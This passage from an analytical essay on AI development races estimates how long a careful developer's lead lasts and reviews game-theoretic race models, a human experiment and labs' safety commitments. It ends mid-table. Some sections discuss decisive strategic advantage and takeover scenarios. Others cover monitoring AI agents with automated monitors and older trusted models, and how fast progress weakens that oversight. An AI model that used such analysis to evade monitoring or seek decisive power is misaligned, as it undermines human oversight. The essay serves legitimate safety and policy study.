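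|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading American company | 2.8 months | 1.4 | 3.8 months | None |
| Leading open-weight developer | 4 months | 1.7 | 5 months | 1 month |
| Chinese developer, by release dates | 6.5 months | 2.9 | 7.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Chinese developer, with two hidden months | 8.5 months | 6.7 | 9.5 months | 5.5 months |

The equivalent ratios are well below the measured 5 to 16 in all but the last row, because followers copy the leader and are limited by more than computing power. A careful project that needs six months of safety work after finishing its predictor requires a ratio above 2. It would have enough time against a Chinese developer, but not against another leading American company or an open-weight developer four months behind. If the rival needs only a rough model of people, the required ratio rises to 10, and none of the four cases leaves enough time.

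The time a careful developer has therefore depends on which of its rivals are reckless. A careful American company could be eight months ahead of every Chinese developer and still have less than four months if one of its American competitors were willing to build the planner. If any rival stole the finished predictor's weights, the lead would disappear, leaving only *d*, which is one month in this example, or 17 days at the ratio DeepSeek reported for R1.

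## Whether a short lead can grow into a decisive one

If a developer with a lead of a few months uses its AI to automate its own research, its lead in capability could grow much larger. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, and the leading developer enters this loop first. A careful project that seems to have too little time might then pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. But a careful project also needs a lead in time, which may not grow even as automated research widens the gap in capability.

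### Four months that turn into twelve

Suppose the careful project is four months ahead of a reckless rival when its AI becomes good enough to triple the speed of its research. The rival's AI reaches the same level four months later. By then the careful project has made twelve months' worth of ordinary progress, so its lead has grown from four months of ordinary progress to twelve. On software tasks, where the time horizon has been doubling about every four months, the leader's AI could then do tasks eight times as long as the rival's, instead of twice as long.

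Safety work reduces this gain. Let *L* be the lead in months, *k* the speed-up, and σ the share of its time and computing power that the careful project spends on safety. When the rival starts to speed up, the gap in months of ordinary progress is

$$G=kL(1-\sigma).$$

From then on the rival also works at speed *k*, but spends nothing on safety. It draws level when the careful project has made k(1 − σ)t months of progress and the rival k(t − L), which happens at

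$$t=\frac{L}{\sigma}.$$

With a four-month lead and a threefold speed-up, counting from the day the careful project's research speeds up, this gives:

| Share spent on safety | Gap when the rival speeds up | Rival draws level | Time spent on safety by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 months' progress | Month 16 | 4 months |
| 50% | 6 months' progress | Month 8 | 4 months |
| 67% | 4 months' progress | Month 6 | 4 months |
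| 100% | None | Month 4 | 4 months |

The last column never changes because *k* cancels out. The careful project can use its four months all at once or spread them over more than a year, but faster research doesn't give it a fifth month. If AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, the project could do twelve months' worth of safety research in those four. But the parts of that research that extra labour can't shorten, such as people coming to understand the results, still get only four months.

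If the rival's research only doubles in speed because it has fewer computers, the careful project could spend a third of its effort on safety indefinitely without losing ground. But if the careful project sells access to its AI, the rival can use it to speed up at once. The gap then stays at four months' worth of ordinary progress, which the rival can cover in 40 days.

### Sudden and gradual takeoff

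People have disputed for years whether such a gap could ever be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), among other works, for the view that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes the scenario that Bostrom and Yudkowsky originally had in mind, in which a single project builds a single AI that improves itself in an *intelligence explosion* and gains a decisive strategic advantage. A four-month lead is more than enough if this happens within weeks.

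Paul Christiano expects a more gradual takeoff, in which weaker AI speeds up the economy before the most powerful systems arrive. He describes a sudden takeoff as one in which economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In a gradual takeoff, the leader would compete with rivals who also have very capable AI. Kokotajlo reports that people who hold this view, often citing Christiano, expect projects to trade and steal technology, and coalitions to form against the front-runner.

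Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He thought that for much of history a 30-year technological lead was not enough to dominate the world, but that it plausibly was during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI brings a similar transformation 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and four months falls just inside that range.

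*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) withdraws a key step in the original argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose one project has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 a year. The project then leads by one year. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of only about five weeks.

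Kokotajlo compares two such projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one sets off three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the lead stays at three seconds. The same would happen in the four-month example if the careful project did no safety work. Ideas open to everyone are like a strong wind pushing both cars. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from such ideas, the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

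His correction means that the source of the speed-up matters a lot. AI that a company keeps to itself speeds up only that company, while published methods, distillation and rented access also speed up its rivals. A commenter suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research does, which would make it easier for the leader to keep its ideas secret. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether the effect was strong enough. Training delays would also help the leader. If a rival needed three months to train a model with a copied method, a leader working at triple speed would make nine months' worth of progress in that time.

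After the correction, Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Christiano had agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that a company could gain control of a government instead of fighting it.

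In Tom Davidson's earlier model, takeoff is gradual but fast. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. A four-month lead is a ninth of the first period but a third of the second, so the same lead matters more towards the end.

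Davidson has since worked on this question with Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or helps produce more chips. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, argues that developers will probably automate the faster loops first. According to the note, if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, better software will probably drive most of the acceleration, which would increase the risk that one company or government gains a decisive advantage. The note forecasts a slower takeoff if full automation comes later.

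### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A software loop can also run down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- *The return to research.* Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. The economists therefore set this at 1, which means that 10% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 10% more efficient.
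- *The effect of algorithms on capability.* A 10% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by roughly 0.65 points, which gives a value of 6.5.
- *The effect of capability on research.* This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. Call it ε.

The acceleration sustains itself if

$$1\times\varepsilon\times 6.5>1,$$

so each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive.

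Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the increase would have been more than ninefold.

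At 9%, a 10% improvement in algorithms makes research about 6% more productive. That eventually improves algorithms by another 6%, the next round adds about 3.5%, and later rounds add less and less. Including the original 10%, the total improvement is about 24%. The loop more than doubles the benefit of the original improvement, even though it isn't strong enough to sustain itself. A leader could therefore gain a lot from automated research without an intelligence explosion.

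The 9% is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering usually speeds up more than research as a whole. But an average over the whole period may hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Money could also strengthen the loop, since better AI earns revenue that pays for more computers and data. In the economists' extended model, the software and economic loops together have to exceed 1. The software loop currently contributes about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.4. They work more slowly because a company has to earn or raise money before it can get the computers.

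Bottlenecks could weaken the loop of AI improving AI before the leader has gained much. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total computing power needed by 45%, and even eliminating its share entirely would cut the total by only 50%. The burst of progress would soon end unless AI learned to improve the other process too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar problem at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

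Computing power may be another bottleneck. Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only projects with enough computing power to use them, so a careful project with many AI researchers but no more computing power than its rival might find improvements it can't use.

The leader could also pull ahead in too few areas. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A project might be far ahead at improving training code but only slightly ahead at the practical work needed to stop a rival. Still, they warn that a relatively small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power if progress accelerated.

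### What companies have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. On one test of reproducing published research, AI systems improved from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. That shows they can do more research tasks, but measuring the effect on a company's progress requires data from inside the company.

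In September 2026 Anthropic published such data in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, in *AI is now building AI*). Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas measured.

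Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, according to IT之家's Chinese-language news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using its own AI to rate its own AI's work.

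The index measures who does the work, not how fast the company makes progress. If the 26% were a share of staff time and Claude's part took no time, research would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. A threefold speed-up would require removing two-thirds of the time. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people have to check its work. Among released models, the top score on Epoch AI's index has kept rising at a roughly steady rate, though faster research inside a company might take months to show up there.

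Staff surveys are not much better evidence. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. METR (2026) also reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's case. It criticised the staff survey's sample size, questions and framing, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The shrinking rounds in the calculation above show how such acceleration could happen.

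METR later examined the acceleration from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A careful project may therefore not know how much its own research has sped up, and an outsider is likely to know even less.

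### Less time for each new system

If the threefold speed-up comes, the careful project will get new systems three times as often. Suppose each generation represents six months of ordinary progress and takes three months to study, a time that extra labour can't shorten. At ordinary speed, the project finishes studying each system three months before the next one arrives. At triple speed, a new system arrives every two months, before the project understands the current one.

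The project could stop development during each study, but each stop would use up three months of its four-month lead, so it would have time for only one full study. After that, it would have to leave later systems partly unstudied or let the rival overtake it. Each stop would also mean giving up nine months' worth of progress instead of three, so the project would be under more pressure not to stop.

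Forethought also argues that using older, trusted models to monitor and train newer ones works less well when capabilities rise quickly. If the newest model a project trusts is five months old and progress runs at its ordinary speed, the latest model can do software tasks about 2.4 times as long as the trusted model can. At triple that speed, it can do tasks about 13 times as long. Fast progress also leaves the project less time to do safety research with AI workers it can still control.

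Anthropic already relies on machines for most of this monitoring. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any time in August, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person, according to Raj. If the number of agents tripled and the number of reviewers stayed the same, people would see an even smaller share.

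Anthropic also says that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety in one week of July. It calls this a conservative estimate and notes that safety research often needs people more than computers. In the four-month example, a leader that spent 6% on safety would keep 11.3 of its twelve months of extra progress. But over those four months, safety work would get only about as much computing power as all the company's AI research uses in one week.

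The careful project could instead slow its research down. If it could work at three times normal speed but chose to work at 1.5 times, a rival that went at full speed as soon as it could would catch up in month 8.

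## Whether a leader spends its lead on safety: race models and an experiment

A project that is ahead can use its lead for safety work or try to get further ahead. Researchers have studied this choice with *race models*, which treat developers as players in a game where each player's best choice depends on what the others do. The solution is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would want to change only its own.

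### How much safety a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

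A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) measures how much the team dislikes losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the follower trails the leader by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its expected payoff is then just under s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower will undercut the leader if

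$$s-D>s(1-e),\quad\text{that is, if}\quad es>D.$$

The leader can therefore afford safety of at most D/e, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

For example, suppose *D* is 0.2. If *e* is 1, the leader can set safety no higher than 0.2 without being undercut, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.4, it can set safety as high as 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If it raised safety to 0.7 in the second case, the follower would undercut it, because the follower's expected payoff would be 0.5 from undercutting and only 0.42 from letting the leader win.

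In this model, gaining one unit of capability helps a developer as much as dropping every precaution. If complete safety takes nine months, as in an earlier example, a lead of *L* months corresponds to D = L/9. The table applies this formula to some of the leads that researchers have measured.

| Lead over the closest rival | D | Affordable safety if e = 1 | Affordable safety if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
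| 2.8 months | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 4 months | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 6.5 months | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 |

When *e* is 1, the leader spends exactly its lead on safety, and the follower takes no precautions. When *e* is 0.4, the leader can spend up to two and a half times its lead, because the follower would rather lose than take a bigger risk of disaster. So leaders in this model spend their leads on safety, and disasters happen because the leads are too short.

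The leader gets extra time at low enmity only if the follower fears disaster. If the follower takes no precautions however great the danger, the leader has only *D*. This matches the earlier condition for avoiding preemption when a rival can turn its predictor into a planner almost immediately.

The model also assumes that half the precautions give half the safety. If the first few months of safety work are the most valuable, as Bostrom later suggested, a leader with a third of the time it needs would get more than a third of the benefit.

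### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also work out how the danger changes with the number of teams and what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best team and the second best is μ/(n + 1), so adding teams usually puts a rival closer behind the leader.

With μ at 2 and *e* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

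| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing all choose the same level of safety, s. If one team cuts its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). A leader that can see a rival right behind it has a much stronger reason to cut its precautions.

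In this model, knowing rivals' capabilities sometimes lowers the chance of disaster. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, that chance is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if the teams know everyone's. Adding teams can also lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With μ at 6 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

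In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought developers knew almost nothing, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more about one another, at least about released models.

The warning about information depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a race in which luck also affects who wins. A small lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning, and the race's *decisiveness* is the size of that increase. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners.

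*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary 2022 version of the paper, identifies two opposite effects of revealing capabilities. Rivals who learn that they are close may both cut their precautions, while rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less. The first effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive, with little luck involved. Otherwise the second is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge.

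So a careful project that publishes its position in the race could either calm its rivals or provoke them. Rivals might become more cautious if they learn that none of them has much chance of catching up. But if one of them is a few weeks behind, and a few weeks are enough to decide the race, the project would do better not to publish its position.

### A rival that deploys from behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the first AI can cause a disaster, so a careful leader that finishes first faces no further risk from a reckless rival. The 2022 draft by Emery-Xu and his co-authors instead makes the overall risk depend on the losers' precautions as well as the winner's. The more the losers' precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be the less capable players, who take fewer precautions, and because every player has a reason to rely on the others'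 safety work instead of doing its own.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, also lets states choose when to deploy. Two states acquire knowledge of a technology in three steps. A state that reaches the third can use the technology without risk. Before then, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. A disaster hurts both states, and a state that is behind can still win by deploying first and getting lucky.

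This changes the value of a lead. A state that is slightly behind may deploy the most powerful version of its AI because it expects to lose if it waits. If it caught up, it could use an equally powerful version that it understood better. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the risk of disaster at the same level of power is 11% for a state that is behind and 1% for one that has caught up.

Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the product of enmity and the performance of the weaker technology determines whether a gap between the states is more dangerous than a tie. If the product is high, the gap is more dangerous. If it is lower, the state that is behind waits, and a tie is more dangerous. If it is very low, neither state deploys its technology until it is safe. A lead can therefore make a race more dangerous if the rival is desperate and still has a reasonable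 chance of winning.

The reckless project in the original argument resembles Stafford and colleagues' laggard, except that the laggard might become more cautious if it caught up. The reckless project would not, because it sees no danger.

They also describe *risk compensation*, in which making a technology safer encourages people to use a more dangerous version of it. In an example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, they wait while one is behind, and use the safer version if they draw level. Reducing the powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% therefore raises the risk of the whole race, from about 4% to about 17% with the example's other settings.

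Large improvements in safety still help, and so do small ones if everybody is already deploying the most powerful version. If the reckless project would build its planner anyway, a careful project can help by sharing methods that make the planner slightly safer. But a third developer that had held back might then decide that the planner was safe enough to build.

### Several labs and a commercial prize

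*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several equally advanced labs instead of a leader and a follower. The labs go through a takeoff that starts with AI automating machine learning engineering and ends with AI surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, while another 5% goes to safety and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them hoped to gain.

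The labs also compete for a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning it, but does not guarantee it. If a lab arrives *m* months before a rival, its odds against that rival are

$$e^{\kappa m},$$

where e is the usual mathematical constant (not enmity) and κ is the advantage from arriving a month sooner. Gan sets κ at 0.075. A lead of a year then gives a lab a 55% chance of winning against two rivals who are level with each other, compared with a third if all three are level. A lead of 2.8 months would give it only 38%. If this is realistic, the race is far less decisive than the one Armstrong and colleagues describe.

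To decide how fast to go, a lab compares the benefit of one more month of delay with its cost. The benefit is a reduction in the *cumulative hazard*, which adds up the risk of catastrophe over the whole takeoff. A common rule for all labs would accept the delay if this reduction were worth at least *r*, the monthly rate at which the labs discount later profits. A racing lab requires at least

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

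where *N* is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and a prize worth half the total. The common rule then requires a reduction of 0.25% for each month of delay, while a racing lab requires about 8.3%. Most of the difference comes from the chance to take the prize from the others. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

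| Situation | Computing power used to make AI more capable | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs whose speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
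| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that racing labs would use half their computing power for this research. The row for three racing labs therefore restates the assumptions. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so coordination removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, or takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three racing labs choose 50%.

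The model is more useful for showing what happens when only one lab is careful. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. The careful lab would also arrive about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formulas its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%.

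Better safety research helps, but the labs respond by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept using half their computing power to improve capabilities, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise that share to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. This is a milder form of risk compensation, in which the extra speed cancels about a quarter of the benefit instead of all of it.

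Gan also finds that the labs would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published every discovery about capabilities immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would increase the danger at every lab, so each would have to take the whole risk into account. This result assumes that all the labs fear a catastrophe. Publishing would be the worst policy for a careful project with a reckless rival, because the project would give up its whole lead. Gan acknowledges that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, who are not in the model.

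### Where the models agree

The models disagree about whether a longer lead makes a race safer, but each conclusion depends on a few assumptions.

| Conclusion | Model | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A longer lead allows more safety | Armstrong and colleagues | The highest score wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and positions are known |
| A lead can increase the danger | Stafford and colleagues | A rival can deploy and win from behind |
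| Revealing capabilities increases the danger | Armstrong and colleagues | Even a tiny advantage wins the race, and in most cases enmity is high |
| Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck has a large effect on who wins |
| Better safety methods can increase the danger | Stafford and colleagues | The danger is what makes somebody hold back |
| One lab's restraint achieves little | Gan | Several labs compete for one prize, and none has a lead |

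The models' results are more consistent on competition itself. In the models that include enmity, a stronger dislike of losing increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. Additional competitors usually increase the danger too, though for different reasons. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, they put a closer rival behind the leader, while in Gan's model each extra lab is another competitor to take the prize from.

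Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to Gan, they find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more developers, a larger share goes to speed. In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own computing power when others join, so adding labs also adds computing power. If each extra lab also brings its own hazard, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates, from one lab to five.

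Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that keeps rising. They race indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither firm can be sure that the other is holding back. Secrecy can therefore be useful in a one-off race, but a problem when players want to restrain each other over time.

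A mathematical model from the research organisation RAND also suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development. It assumes developers decide based on the *perceived* benefits of being first and the *perceived* risks. This points to a weakness of the other models, whose players know how likely a disaster is. A project could be reckless simply because it puts the risk at 1% when its careful rival puts it at 50%. Making the reckless project care more about disaster would then do little, but good evidence about the danger might change its behaviour.

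Gan's model also starts with no leader and fixes each lab's spending on safety, so it can't show how much of an existing lead a lab would choose to spend on safety.

### An experiment on falling behind

People may not behave as equilibrium models predict, so Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a race for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 participants on the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology.

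In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds.

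The player who was furthest ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and the difference between the groups was less than 0.03 standard deviations. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90%. Players' general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either, though the researchers had expected it to.

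The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize, and their average payoff rises to about 99 units with a maximum risk of 90%, or 103 with a maximum of 60%. The first Unsafe choice is well worth the risk in either case, as is gaining a tiny advantage in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

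People in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the other two groups. However, the researchers added this group later, and more of its participants were from South Africa (69%, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group). After they controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

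The result in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. These cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people:

- *The opponent's last choice.* For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.
- *Position in the race.* When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%.
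- *The first choice.* Players who began with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later, though this was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

The evidence on copying is the strongest of the three, but it weakened in an analysis that allowed some pairs to be more inclined to choose Unsafe than others. In that analysis, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Some of what looks like copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

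The evidence on position is much weaker, and falling behind made risky choices more likely only for some players. The effect of position only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and lost it when the researchers left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). The effect also changed direction after a player had chosen Unsafe. If that player's opponent had chosen Safe, each step ahead increased the odds of another Unsafe choice by about 19%.

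A player's position also depended on earlier choices. A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often, so someone who was one step ahead had chosen it exactly two more times than the opponent. Because the researchers did not assign leads at random, it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits of the players who got there. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates don't show cause and effect.

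They also built a model in which players copy successful strategies. It favours always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, starting with Unsafe and then copying the opponent at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying the opponent at 90%. The model fits the data best when players imitate success only weakly and often choose strategies at random, so it explains the general pattern better than it predicts what any one person would do.

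The stakes were small, with total bonuses of at most £5. Every game had two players under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show whether people would have chosen Safe more often without a rival. A setback also hurt only the winner, so a player who fell behind had no reason to fear the opponent's risky choices. In a real AI race, a disaster caused by a reckless project could also harm a careful project that had fallen behind it.

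## What leading developers have promised and done with their leads

Anthropic's founders thought that a careful company could make AI safer by helping to build it. Whether they were right depends on how such a company uses its position. Several developers have made written promises about this, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some time for safety.

### The case for being at the front

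Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company reasons that many organisations can build powerful AI, so the danger depends on how they build it. A leading company can develop safety methods and publish them for others to use, and it can influence competitors through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

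Amodei wants to make rivals more careful, and adds that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His plan requires influence but not necessarily a long lead. In Cohen's plan, by contrast, the careful project uses its lead to stop everyone else from running a dangerous planner. Amodei's plan could work on a company that wants the same recruits and customers, but it would do little about a developer that sees no danger and can hire without showing any caution, like the reckless project in the original argument.

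In that case, Amodei has other reasons to stay near the front. He expects powerful AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He also told TIME, in *Inside Anthropic*, that identifying the dangers requires building and studying powerful systems.

The obvious objection is that another strong competitor makes everyone go faster. Amodei accepts this, saying that the race to the top works best for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's rivals then join two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, so the first race doesn't make up for the second. Amodei agrees that a company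 could also set an example from second place, but he thinks it would have less influence there.

The harm from the extra speed depends on when it comes. If every developer speeds up equally, the careful project's lead stays the same, but everyone has less time before powerful systems arrive. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, speeding up the field in those years did little harm to safety research, though it also left less time to write laws.

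By the same reasoning, speeding up the field now is much more harmful. Amodei thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

According to TIME, Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's decision probably cost it billions of dollars. The episode suggests that the race would have happened without Anthropic, and that one company's restraint may delay a race by only a few months. By March 2024 Anthropic was selling Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

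Some evidence also supports the race to the top. After Anthropic published its safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic's policy led to the others, and Anthropic has since weakened its own.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published commitments that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Charter (2018) covers a careful rival that is about to succeed. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cover a careless rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers both kinds of rival.

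| Document | What the rival does | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Is careful and close to building human-level AI first | To stop competing and help the rival |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, though it may relax them |
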